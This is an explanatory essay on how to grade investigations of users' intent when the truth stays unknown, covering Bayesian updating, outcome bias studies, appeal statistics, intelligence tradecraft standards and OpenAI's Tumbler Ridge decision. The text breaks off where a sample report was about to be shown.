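# Judging the quality of an investigation when the ground truth is unknown

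## What is being judged when nobody knows what the user intended?

Companies that run online services investigate some of their users. An investigator, who may be a person or an AI agent, reviews an account's activity and writes down what the user was probably trying to do, such as break into a bank or test the bank's defences under contract. The user or account under investigation is the subject, and the investigator's conclusion, together with any probability attached to it, is the verdict. The ground truth is what the subject really intended or did. When it is known, the grader (the person or model that scores the investigation) can compare the verdict with it. Very often nobody ever learns the ground truth, so the grader has to find something else to score.

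### Who investigates users

Banks do this work when they look for fraud and money laundering, and social platforms do it when they moderate accounts. Security operations centres, the teams that watch a company's network and email for attackers, do it full-time. AI companies have their own misuse teams. Peyerl (2026), in *Building the Future of AI*, describes OpenAI's, the team at the maker of ChatGPT, as a small group of former law-enforcement officers, weapons specialists, psychologists, geopolitical analysts and engineers.

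OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child-exploitation tips in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. It made far fewer referrals to the police, with over 200 in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline for that figure. Neither figure measures how many of the reports were correct.

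AI agents now do a good deal of the investigating, though the companies describe the agents' share of the work with anecdotes and counts rather than percentages. Peyerl explains that OpenAI first searches the traffic for weak signals, using embeddings (numerical representations of text that let a computer find passages with similar meanings) and classifiers that need little compute. Models then cluster and grade the results. A group of agents with separate roles (a director, examiners of forensic and outside evidence, an editor, a verifier) can draft a report before the human investigator wakes up. Peyerl speaks of "thousands" of agents but says the number is a rough indication. People stay involved in cases that may go to the police, while fraud and scam cases can be much more automated.

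Elsewhere the agents have more freedom. *Evaluating Agentic Learning Harness Capabilities Without Labels via the Scaling Hypothesis* (Luthra, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the email-security firm Sublime Security that decides whether messages are malicious. For most customers it works autonomously and blocks thousands of emails a day. At the software company Salesforce, a network of agents working alongside human analysts can get from an alert to containment in under ten minutes, according to *Beyond the Chatbot* (Smith and Sharma, 2026). A monitoring system there reduces 1.8 million daily prompts to fewer than 30 alerts (Rittinghouse and Huang, *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, 2026). At Meta, the project to apply language models to content moderation grew into an organisation, as its founder, Joshua Saxe, recalls in *What it was like working on LLMs and security at Meta (2022-2026)*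 (2026).

### A running example

A user of an AI service asks for scripts that scan a network for weak points. The user mentions a client and then asks for a copy of a bank's login page.

There are at least three explanations. The user might be a tester at a security firm that runs authorised break-in attempts for banks, where a fake login page is a normal tool for checking whether staff will type in their passwords. A student might want the same things for a course. An intruder would use the page to steal credentials. Suppose that before seeing the login-page request, the investigator uses the scanning scripts and the mention of a client to assign probabilities of 0.6 to a tester, 0.3 to a student and 0.1 to an intruder. The investigator also estimates that a tester would ask for the login page with probability 0.3, a student with probability 0.05 and an intruder with probability 0.6.

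Bayes' rule combines the two sets of numbers. For each explanation, the investigator multiplies the starting probability by the probability of the request under that explanation, then divides by the sum of the three products so that the results add up to one.

| Explanation | Starting probability | Probability of the request | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised tester | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.180 | 0.71 |
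| Student | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.06 |
| Intruder | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.060 | 0.24 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | 0.255 | 1 (before rounding) |

For the intruder, the full calculation is

$$P(\text{intruder}\mid\text{request})=\frac{0.1\times 0.6}{0.6\times 0.3+0.3\times 0.05+0.1\times 0.6}=\frac{0.060}{0.255}\approx 0.24.$$

The request more than doubles the probability of an intruder and nearly rules out a student. A tester is still the most likely explanation, because testers were six times as common as intruders to begin with and an intruder is only twice as likely as a tester to make the request.

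If the investigator reports "about 24% intruder", learning the next day whether the user was a tester or an intruder would not show that the report was wrong. The report made a tester the most likely explanation, but it also gave an intruder about one chance in four, and events with that probability are common. A single outcome can refute a probability only if the investigator put it at zero or one.

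A single outcome can at most favour one report over another. If a colleague had reported 5%, finding an intruder would favour the 24% report by 4.8 to 1 (0.24 against 0.05), while finding a harmless user would favour the colleague's report by only 1.25 to 1 (0.95 against 0.76). Testing the 24% properly would take many similar cases with known answers. If the figure is right, about 24 in every 100 should involve an intruder.

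The answer also depends heavily on the investigator's starting probabilities. If they had been 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the same request would have put the probability of an intruder at 0.42. A grader can look into whether 0.1 or 0.2 was the better starting probability for an intruder without knowing who the user was, using evidence such as how often similar accounts had turned out to be malicious.

### Why intent is hard to check

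An account's log contains words and actions, but intent is a mental state that the investigator has to infer. A longer log provides more evidence for that inference but doesn't remove the need for it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that trained people assess flagged accounts in context partly because automated systems may pick up worrying signals without fully capturing "intent or nuance". These reviewers read the surrounding conversation and look for patterns over time, but they still have to infer intent.

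The same actions can also serve different aims. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian influence operation that ran a sham research centre in Latin America through an invented persona. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded from the available evidence that the centre's local employees did not know they were working for a Russian group, but an employee who did know could have done the same work.

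Asking the subject isn't enough to establish intent, because the subject may lie. For some offences, deception is part of the definition. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics that hide the actors' true identity or intentions. In the running example, an intruder who knows that professional testers get more leeway will also mention a client, so the mention is weak evidence of which of the two is typing. A signed contract that the bank confirms would be much stronger evidence, since few intruders could produce one.

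### Four ways the truth can be missing

Often nobody ever learns what the user intended. In the running example, the AI service closes the account, the user goes elsewhere or gives up, and no bank complains. The ban itself may be why no bank complains, since it could have prevented a theft that would have exposed the user as an intruder.

Sometimes the truth becomes known only later. In June 2025 OpenAI detected activity related to gun violence on a ChatGPT account and banned it without telling the police. Eight months later the account's user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, a case that the lawyer 정 (2026) reviews in *[AI & LAW] 오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*. Anyone who graded the June investigation during those eight months would have done so without knowing about the killings.

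In other settings, the truth comes out for only some cases, and those cases are a skewed sample. Luthra and colleagues write that Sublime's customers send feedback when the email agent has made a mistake with serious or visible consequences, and almost never when it was right. Judged by that feedback alone, the agent would seem to be nearly always wrong. Treating silence as approval would overstate the agent's accuracy, because customers also stay silent when it blocks a harmless email that nobody misses.

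Finally, people may dispute the truth even when they have plenty of facts. The user in the running example might have a real contract with the bank, which the user reads as covering staff passwords and the bank reads as covering only its network. Tumbler Ridge has led to disputes of this sort in court. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reports that British Columbia's government is suing OpenAI and asserts that one telephone call to the police could have prevented the shooting. 정 points out that nobody has yet proved how specific the conversations were, who decided against calling the police, or whether a call would have stopped the attack. A court can rule on all of this, but no record can directly show what would have happened if someone had called.

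### Verdict, process, report and action

An investigation can be judged on four different things, and an investigator can do well on one and badly on another.

The verdict in the running example is the set of probabilities 0.71, 0.06 and 0.24. The process is how the investigator reached them: whether they read the account's earlier conversations, looked for signs that the client existed, considered the student at all, and had a reason for giving the intruder a starting probability of 0.1. A process score is a grade for the process, given without knowledge of the outcome.

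The person who must decide works from the written report. An investigator who has carefully arrived at 24% can still write "possible malicious actor", which one reader will take to mean 5% and another 60%. Fluent prose can also hide that nobody checked anything, which matters more once agents draft the reports. Readers also value the explanation for its own sake. According to Saxe's *The dam on AI security automation will break*, one surprise of bringing AI into security work was that analysts preferred detectors they could understand to more accurate ones they could not.

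The action is what the company does next, and it depends on the possible harms as well as the probabilities. Let H be the harm that a ban prevents if the user is an intruder, and C the harm it does if the user is harmless. With a 24% probability that the user is an intruder, a ban is worth it when 0.24 × H exceeds 0.76 × C, which means H must be more than about 3.2 times C. Two companies could accept the same verdict and reasonably act differently because they weigh these harms differently. A company might also ask the user for proof of authorisation, which an honest tester could provide with little effort.

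OpenAI's account of Tumbler Ridge depends on this difference between verdict and action. According to 정, the company says the conversations met its standard for a ban but not its higher standard for notifying the police. The plaintiffs allege that the safety team recommended telling the police and that management chose only to ban the account; OpenAI denies that particular executives took part in the decision. If the plaintiffs are right, the investigators may have judged the danger well and management failed to act properly on it. If OpenAI is right about its standards, a critic could still argue that investigators underestimated the danger or that the company set the bar for calling the police too high, and each problem would need a different remedy.

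Similarly, a verdict can be correct even if the process that produced it was poor, and vice versa. Suppose the investigator in the running example concludes that the user is most likely a tester.

| | Verdict right: the user was a tester | Verdict wrong: the user was an intruder |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound process** | The investigator read the whole history, weighed all three explanations and put the tester first. | The investigator did the same work, but this intruder had left nothing in the log that a tester would not also leave. |
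| **Unsound process** | The investigator saw the word "client" and stopped reading. The user happened to be honest. | The investigator stopped at "client" and missed earlier messages about hiding from the bank's fraud team. |

Sound work ends in a wrong verdict more often than one might expect. If the probabilities in the example are exactly right, an investigator who names the tester will be wrong in about 29% of such cases (the student's share plus the intruder's), and more care with the same log would not lower that figure. When the truth stays unknown, the grader cannot tell which column a case belongs to but can still inspect the row. Not knowing the outcome may even make it easier to judge the row fairly, since people who know how a case ended tend to rate the same decision as better or worse accordingly (outcome bias).

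### Saxe's argument for grading the reasoning

Security teams have had this problem with their AI agents. In a March talk, *The Hard Part Isn't Building the Agent*, Saxe (2026) argued that evaluating autonomous security agents is a bigger obstacle than building them. The usual measures are precision (the share of flagged cases that are truly malicious), recall (the share of malicious cases that the system flags) and the F-score, which combines the two. All of them compare the agent's answers with labels that somebody assigned earlier, and Saxe argued that in security those labels are structurally noisy.

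When the thing sought is rare, even a small error rate in the labels can give an accurate investigator a low score. An AI-written review of Saxe's talk mentions label noise of 1–3%. If 100 of 10,000 accounts belong to intruders and 2% of the labels in each group are wrong, the labels mark 98 real intruders and 198 innocent users as intruders. A perfect investigator, who flags exactly the 100 real intruders, matches 98 of the 296 "intruder" labels and gets a recall of 33%. An investigator who had learned to make the labellers' mistakes would score higher.

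Saxe's remedy is to evaluate an agent as one would a human security engineer, by the quality of its reasoning. The agenda in *[un]prompted Conference* (2026) also lists evidence gathering and tool use as things to measure, and a grader can score all three against a rubric, or list of criteria. The length of an agent's work is another reason to judge it this way. A validation set, labelled examples kept back for testing, was enough to show whether a change had improved a malware classifier. Saxe says in *Lessons Learned in Building Agents for Cyber Defense* that this method does not carry over to an agent that spends an hour on a single investigation.

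In the same abstract, however, Saxe calls for measuring how agents behave in production, and the slides for *The dam on AI security automation will break* set continuously refreshed, annotated production data as the goal. This is compatible with the case against noisy labels if the annotations cover how the agent worked as well as what it concluded. The arithmetic above suggests that the case is strong. It gives a team good reason to distrust a recall of 33%, but it doesn't show whether the agents whose reasoning looks best also catch the most intruders.

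## Why not wait and see who turns out to be right?

Once some cases resolve, we can count how often the investigator was right instead of grading their reasoning, but those cases are harder to use than they look. People who know how a case ended become worse at judging how somebody handled it, and the cases whose outcomes become known aren't representative of the rest.

### Outcome bias in experiments

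*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) is the classic demonstration that knowing the outcome changes how people judge a decision. In the first of its five experiments, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania read 15 short medical cases and rated "the quality of thinking" behind each decision, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students read this case twice, well apart in the sequence. In one version the operation succeeded, and in the other the patient died. The average rating was 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death, although the physician had the same information both times.

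Across all seven matched pairs, success raised the students' ratings by an average of 0.70 points. The effect was modest, and in 46% of comparisons the students gave both versions the same rating. Many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the design probably hid some of the bias.

A patient's death could be a sign that the physician overlooked something the case description leaves out, so the students may have been sensible to consider it. Baron and Hershey tried to rule out this explanation by using bets on a fair roulette wheel, where there is nothing to overlook. In one bet, a man can take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. Forty students rated his choice on a scale from −30 to 30.

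| The man's choice | What happened | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the gamble | Wins $300 | 7.5 |
| Takes the gamble | Wins nothing | −6.5 |
| Takes the $200 | The gamble would have lost | 15.1 |
| Takes the $200 | The gamble would have won | 9.3 |

The result in the last two rows is odder, since the man receives the same $200 in both. The students thought less of his decision only because the option he turned down would have paid off.

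In the final experiment, 111 students imagined a partner who bets twice on drawing a red card, once from a deck of unknown composition and once from an ordinary one. For 58 of the students, the partner started with the unknown deck. Switching to the ordinary deck makes more sense after a loss than after a win, because a black card suggests that the unknown deck is short of reds. But these students gave more weight to the outcome than to the reasoning. For a winning partner, 13 of 29 became more willing to let the partner decide for them and 1 became less willing, while for a losing partner 3 became more willing and 12 less.

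These were small samples of students at one university. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the first experiment with 692 people recruited online, using a plan they had registered in advance. Each participant saw only one outcome for a given decision, so nobody could copy an earlier answer. The gap between ratings after success and after failure was between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. The designs differed, so the increase is hard to interpret exactly. If ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.77 means that a randomly chosen person who read about a success gives a higher rating than one who read about a failure about 71% of the time, and a gap of 1.1 raises this to 78%.

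The newer design is also closer to a real review, where the grader sees one case with one ending.

Telling graders to disregard the outcome is unlikely to be enough. Among participants who said that outcomes should not count, Aiyer and colleagues still found a gap of 0.64 standard deviations, though the estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 0.21 to 1.08). Baron and Hershey had also seen this when they questioned eight students afterwards. Four were sure that they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successes higher.

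### Do experts do better?

Professional training doesn't seem to remove the effect. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases where something had gone wrong. Each real case was paired with an invented version that changed only the injury, from temporary to permanent or the reverse. The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed to permanent and rose by 28 points when it was changed to temporary.

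Some of that shift may be reasonable inference. A case summary always leaves things out, and a reviewer might take a permanent injury as a sign of mistakes that the summary doesn't mention. Unlike the roulette bets, the anaesthesia cases allow for this inference, so the 31 points are better read as the total effect of knowing the outcome than as a measure of bias alone. The total effect is what matters to anyone running a review panel, because the panel would have reached another conclusion about the same care if the patient's outcome had been different.

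Graders are also prone to a related error, hindsight bias. Baron and Hershey cite Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 finding that people who know how something ended overestimate how likely it would have seemed beforehand. A grader who learns that the user in the running example was an intruder will tend to overestimate how strongly the log suggested one, and so think the investigator's 24% was too low. Outcome bias can lower the grade even if the grader accepts the 24%, so the two biases together can lower it further.

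### Which outcomes come to light

A team that counts errors instead of relying on human judgement may learn the truth about only some of its cases. Suppose an AI service suspends 100 accounts for suspected intrusion. Twenty users appeal and 10 of them win. Even if the appeals panel is always right, the team knows only that 10 accounts were wrongly suspended and 10 rightly. The share of wrongful suspensions could be anywhere from 10%, if the other 80 were all justified, to 90%, if none were.

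It is tempting to say 50%, since half the appeals succeeded. That would be correct only if innocent users and intruders were equally likely to appeal. Let *w* be the number of wrongly suspended users, *a* the share of them who appeal, and *b* the share of rightly suspended users who appeal. The data require only that

$$a\,w = 10 \quad\text{and}\quad b\,(100-w)=10,$$

and many combinations satisfy both equations.

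| Wrongly suspended | Share of them who appeal | Share of rightly suspended users who appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 11% |
| 20 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 50 | 20% | 20% |
| 90 | 11% | 100% |

One can argue for the upper rows because a tester with a paying client has a reason to appeal, while an intruder can open a new account. But a student who wanted the scripts for a course might not bother to appeal, and some intruders will appeal because they have nothing to lose. The appeal figures aren't enough to determine whether the upper rows are right.

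Comparisons between investigators are also unreliable. If a second investigator also suspends 100 accounts and 20 users appeal, but only 5 win, the share of wrongful suspensions is between 5% and 85%. Judged by successful appeals, the second investigator looks twice as good as the first but could easily be worse.

More appeals of the same kind would not help much, but a random sample of the silent accounts would. If the team picked 20 of the 80 at random, investigated each until it was sure, and found 4 wrongful suspensions, the best estimate for the whole group would be 10 + 80 × 0.2 = 26. The uncertainty would still run from roughly 15% to 45% because the sample is small, but that is far narrower than 10% to 90%. However, it may be impossible for the team to be sure about intent. Planted cases avoid that problem because the team knows the answers in advance.

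Appeals don't reveal mistakes about the accounts that the investigator cleared, because nobody appeals a decision to leave their account alone. A missed intruder comes to light only if a victim complains and somebody traces the theft back to the account.

### Bank examiners and courts

Some institutions have long judged the process. US banks must file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury when they suspect a customer of laundering money or committing certain other crimes, and they often never learn what came of it. Government examiners must still decide whether a bank is handling these reports properly. The examination manual of the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, through which US bank regulators coordinate, calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment". It directs examiners to assess whether the bank has an effective process for making these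 decisions, and to review individual decisions to test that process. If a bank followed its procedures and decided not to file, examiners should not criticise it unless the failure to file was significant or there is evidence of bad faith.

A failure can look more "significant" once the customer turns out to have been a launderer. Examiners also need a written record to apply the standard. In October 2025, the Treasury's financial-crime unit and the banking regulators published answers to common questions, which said that banks do not have to document a decision not to file. This saves banks a good deal of paperwork on harmless customers, but examiners may find no reasoning to assess in the cases where a bank could have missed something.

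American courts apply a similar rule to police searches. In *United States v. Di Re* (1948), officers had searched a man without good grounds and found counterfeit ration coupons on him. The Supreme Court held that this discovery could not make the search lawful, because a search is "good or bad when it starts". The rule also protects the police. In *Maryland v. Garrison* (1987), officers got a warrant for a third-floor apartment, believing it was the only one on the floor, and searched a neighbour's home by mistake. The Court judged the warrant by what the officers knew, or had a duty to discover, when they applied for it, and upheld it.

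"Had a duty to discover" is a useful addition when grading investigations because, without it, an investigator could earn a good grade by reading very little and reasoning well about what they read.

### How the Tumbler Ridge killings changed the view of an investigation

OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025, and the decision attracted no public attention. Van Rootselaar committed the Tumbler Ridge killings on 10 February 2026. Eleven days later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) described the decision, which then became a national controversy.

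The company gave its reasons in a letter to Canada's AI minister. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then considered both a ban and a police referral. On what they could see at the time, they had not identified "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI had also argued that too many referrals can do harm. The law firm Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* notes the company's statement that officers arriving unannounced could distress a young person. (Edelson represents victims' families and presents the decision critically.)

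Canadian politicians were unpersuaded. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said the killings "could have been prevented" and that AI companies could not be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Geist (2026) conceded that, with hindsight, a referral would have been better than a ban alone. But he argued that the company "should be judged based on its processes" and on whether it followed them. He also warned that low reporting thresholds would expose harmless users to police investigations.

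Geist's standard is the right one for grading the June review, but it doesn't automatically clear OpenAI, because a company can faithfully follow a bad rule. O'Leary acknowledged in the letter that the old criteria could miss a dangerous user who didn't discuss the target, means and timing of an attack in a chat. The company had loosened the criteria "several months" before the letter and would refer the same account under the new ones. Global News asked exactly when the change took place but had received no answer when it published its report. The date matters because if OpenAI changed the rule before February, it had found the weakness before the killings, and one would then want to know whether it reconsidered the accounts it had already banned.

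The killings also can't show whether the new threshold is better, because that depends on how many other accounts OpenAI would refer to the police under it. Few people would object if one in 50 referrals identified a future killer, but one in 50,000 would be a much harder choice. The minister, Evan Solomon, said OpenAI would review earlier flagged cases under the new criteria, which could supply part of that count. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* notes that the company did not specifically confirm this.

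The most serious criticism concerns what people inside OpenAI thought in June 2025. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes plaintiffs' allegations that the company's investigators found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the police, but the public relations team overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies that political or public relations considerations played any part. If the investigators did write such a recommendation, it would be far better evidence than anything critics have said since February, because the investigators could not have known what would happen.

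More of the record may soon be public, although OpenAI is contesting some of the proceedings. It has asked the California court to dismiss the victims' lawsuits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, and in October it challenged an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents. In early December a US federal judge ordered the release of the shooter's ChatGPT conversations with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). The public will then be able to read much of what OpenAI's reviewers could have read. But these readers will already know about the killings, and the experiments suggest that the warning signs will therefore seem more obvious than they did in June 2025.

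### Freezing the evidence and hiding the outcome

Knowing the outcome can bias graders, so they should not be told it. For diagnostic errors, PSNet, the US government's patient-safety website, recommends that reviewers not learn what happened to the patient and that an independent panel assess the care using a structured method. It notes that radiologists who know a patient's outcome read the same chest X-ray differently from those who don't.

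For an investigation of a user, this has to start before anyone knows the outcome. When the investigator submits a verdict, the system saves a copy of everything available at that point: the account's log, the results of any searches, the company's rules that day, and the verdict with its probabilities. The copy should include material the investigator never opened. In the running example, an investigator who stopped at the word "client" missed earlier messages about hiding from the bank's fraud team, and a grader can only notice this if the copy includes those messages. It should exclude anything discovered later. OpenAI found Van Rootselaar's second account only after the shooting, so that account should not affect the grade for the June review, although it is relevant to how well the company detects banned users who return.

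The grader then scores the frozen file and commits to the score before anyone reveals the outcome. Baron and Hershey recommend a weaker safeguard, in which reviewers re-analyse a bad result from the decision maker's point of view at the time. This is worth doing when blinding is impossible, but it relies on the kind of mental effort their own participants failed at.

The choice of cases can reveal the outcome. If a company only reviews investigations after something terrible has happened, its graders will know that every case ended badly. Mixing in randomly chosen cases, most of them with no known outcome, prevents this. It is harder to hide the outcome of a notorious case, since any competent grader would recognise the Tumbler Ridge account. The best substitute may be to grade other files that the same team handled under the same rules in the same month, which would at least show how the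 team usually worked.

### Does this waste information?

A reasonable objection is that outcomes carry real information and that a grader who refuses to look at them is throwing it away. Baron and Hershey accept part of this. When a grader can't see what the decision maker knew, the outcome is a legitimate clue. Suppose half of a company's investigators are careful and miss 10% of intruders, while the other half are careless and miss 40%. A grader who knows only that an investigator missed an intruder should raise the probability of carelessness from 50% to

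$$\frac{0.5\times0.4}{0.5\times0.4+0.5\times0.1}=80\%.$$

If the grader can read the full record and see whether the investigator was careful, learning that the conclusion was wrong adds little or nothing to the assessment. Outcomes therefore deserve more weight when records are thin, and Baron and Hershey add that this is especially so when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators. For example, it is fair to judge a company by its results if it withholds its files.

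Outcomes also have a proper use after the grading. A disaster is a good reason to open a review, even if the reviewers shouldn't be told about the disaster. A long series of outcomes can also be used to correct an investigator's probabilities. Suppose an investigator gives a 24% chance of an intruder in each of 100 separate cases, and 40 of them involve one. Chance is a poor explanation, since it would usually move the count only 4 or so away from 24. The investigator has been underestimating the danger and needs different starting probabilities, however sensible each report looked. This works only if the team learns the truth about all 100 cases or a random sample of them. If it hears only about cases where a victim complained, it has the same selection problem as with the appeals.

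## What do intelligence tradecraft standards require?

US intelligence agencies have to judge what other people intend and often never learn whether they were right, so they need a way to grade analysis without relying on the outcome. Since 2007, they have had a common set of written standards, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). It lists nine tradecraft standards, or rules for sound analysis, and evaluators score samples of finished reports against them.

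### Two intelligence failures and a law

US intelligence agencies did not foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001. In October 2002 they wrongly concluded in a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for the country's leaders, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Congress responded with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to coordinate the agencies and required regular reviews of their reports.

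*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018) quotes the Act's instructions to reviewers, who must check whether a report used all available sources, described their reliability, expressed uncertainty properly, kept evidence apart from the analyst's assumptions and considered alternatives where appropriate. *Benchmarking Best Practices* (Bishop, 2024) counts four tradecraft standards in the Act, then eight, and nine in the 2015 version of ICD 203.

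### The nine standards

The directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysis to be objective, politically independent, timely, based on all available information and sound in its tradecraft. Its nine tradecraft standards define sound tradecraft. The right-hand column below applies them to the running example of the user who wants a copy of a bank's login page.

| Standard | What it requires | In a report on the user |
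|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources | Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods, including possible deception. | List the conversations the investigator read, and note that only the user's own word supports the existence of a client. |
| 2. Uncertainty | Give the likelihood of major judgements, the confidence in their basis and the causes of doubt. | Put the probability of an intruder at about 24% and explain what could change it. |
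| 3. Evidence and inference | Separate information from assumptions and judgements, and explain what follows if an assumption is wrong. | "The user asked for the login page" is information. "The user wants to steal passwords" is a judgement. |
| 4. Alternatives | Identify and assess plausible rival explanations. | Assess the tester, the student and the intruder, with signs that would point to each. |
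| 5. Relevance | Address what the findings mean for the reader. | Explain what the user could do with the page, and whether proof of authorisation would be easy to get. |
| 6. Argument | Put the main message first, support it and acknowledge contrary information. | Open with the verdict and include the evidence against it. |
| 7. Consistency | Explain how the judgement compares with earlier ones. | If a colleague cleared the account last month, explain what has changed. |
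| 8. Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgement the information allows, state it clearly and don't avoid hard questions. | Name the likeliest explanation if the evidence favours one. |
| 9. Visuals | Use charts, tables or images where they help. | Add a timeline if the order of the requests matters. |

Standards 3 and 4 matter most for judging intent, because intent never appears in the log. Writing that the requests are "consistent with an intruder" tells the reader very little if they are just as consistent with a tester.

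The directive's broader requirements also apply to company investigations. Political independence would mean that an investigator doesn't soften a verdict because the user is a valuable customer. The investigator who stopped reading at the word "client" broke the requirement to use all available information. That lapse is hard to detect from a finished report because authors rarely mention material they didn't read.

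Standard 1 requires more of a report when software does some of the reading. If an AI agent searched the log, the report should describe that search as part of the method. The Belfer Center's *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024) recommends amending the standards to cover analysts' use of AI tools.

### Words for probability

Under standard 2, analysts who express a likelihood in words must use a seven-step scale with two equivalent terms for each step. The UK has a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick, from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment in the Cabinet Office.

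| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
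| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The US ranges meet at their edges, while the British ones mostly have gaps between them. Two of the three probabilities in the running example fall into those gaps. The intruder's 24% lies between "highly unlikely" and "unlikely", and the student's 6% lies between "remote chance" and "highly unlikely". A British analyst would have to round both to the nearest band, which is reasonable because few judgements of intent are precise to within a percentage point or two.

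Either scale can be too coarse for a decision. At a 20% chance of an intruder, a ban is worthwhile only if the harm it would prevent from an intruder is more than 4 times the harm it would do to an innocent user. At 45%, the required ratio falls to about 1.2. American analysts would call both chances "unlikely", so an investigator who has a number should report it along with the word.

The UK's common analytical standards share many of ICD 203's requirements, including objectivity, rigour and clear communication of uncertainty. The main difference is that the 2004 Act requires yearly grading and a report to the legislature, while no British statute does.

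### Why confidence is a separate statement

Likelihood is how probable an event or explanation is, while confidence describes the basis for the analyst's assessment, such as the amount and quality of the evidence and how well the analyst understands the subject. ICD 203 forbids analysts to combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in one sentence, because readers confuse them.

Suppose two investigators both report a 24% chance of an intruder. One has read three messages and guessed how common intruders are, while the other has read two years of conversations and has good figures on similar accounts. Their likelihoods are the same, but a slightly different guess would change the first investigator's estimate considerably.

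Analysts have struggled to separate likelihood from confidence. ICD 203 doesn't define high, moderate or low confidence, and agencies have used different criteria for them. The two ideas also overlap. Poor evidence should usually make a probability less extreme, so "almost certainly an intruder, with low confidence" is close to a contradiction. An investigator can avoid much of this difficulty by naming the weakest assumption and working out how much the probability would change if it were wrong.

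### How evaluators score a report

ODNI's evaluators rate each report as poor (0), fair (1), good (2) or excellent (3) on each standard and add written comments to explain their ratings. Riehle (2025) describes the procedure in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* Two evaluators grade a report separately and then discuss their grades until they agree, after which a third reviews the result. The reports are a random sample of the agencies' output.

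The Defense Intelligence Agency runs its own version of the evaluation programme and chooses evaluators from outside the division that wrote the report. It publishes the scores internally as totals, so that managers can see where analysts need training without using the grades against individuals. In 2020 ODNI said its own programme evaluated hundreds of reports from across the agencies and surveyed thousands of analysts and managers.

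Standard 8 is hard to apply because evaluators usually don't know whether a judgement was accurate. The scale therefore gives it three unnumbered levels of its own: unclear, conditioned and unconditioned. "The user may pose some risk" is unclear, because nothing discovered about the user could contradict it. "If the bank denies hiring anyone, the user is very likely an intruder" is conditioned, and nobody can test it unless the bank replies. "The user is probably a tester" is unconditioned.

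These levels record whether anyone could check the judgement later, so "The user is certainly an intruder" is also unconditioned, even if the investigator has little evidence. Clarity is still worth grading, because vague writing can make accuracy impossible to measure even after the facts come out. Riehle describes a 1951 British review of 36 assessments of communist intentions. The reviewers classed 25 as correct, 3 as incorrect and 8 as "not yet proved incorrect", and admitted that the wording was sometimes equivocal enough to allow the writers a wide margin of error.

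According to Riehle, ODNI leaves standard 8 out of its routine grading and has reported on accuracy only on request. One such report, on the Office of Naval Intelligence in 2016, found that 87% of the intelligence agencies' judgements about the future "tested accurate", against about 56% for the naval office. It also found that 45% of judgements were unclear. Since 56% and 45% add up to roughly 100%, "tested accurate" may only mean that a judgement was clear enough to test. In that case, even the 87% figure would not show how many predictions were correct.

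### Grading two reports on the same user

Here is a report on the running example that follows the standards fairly well.

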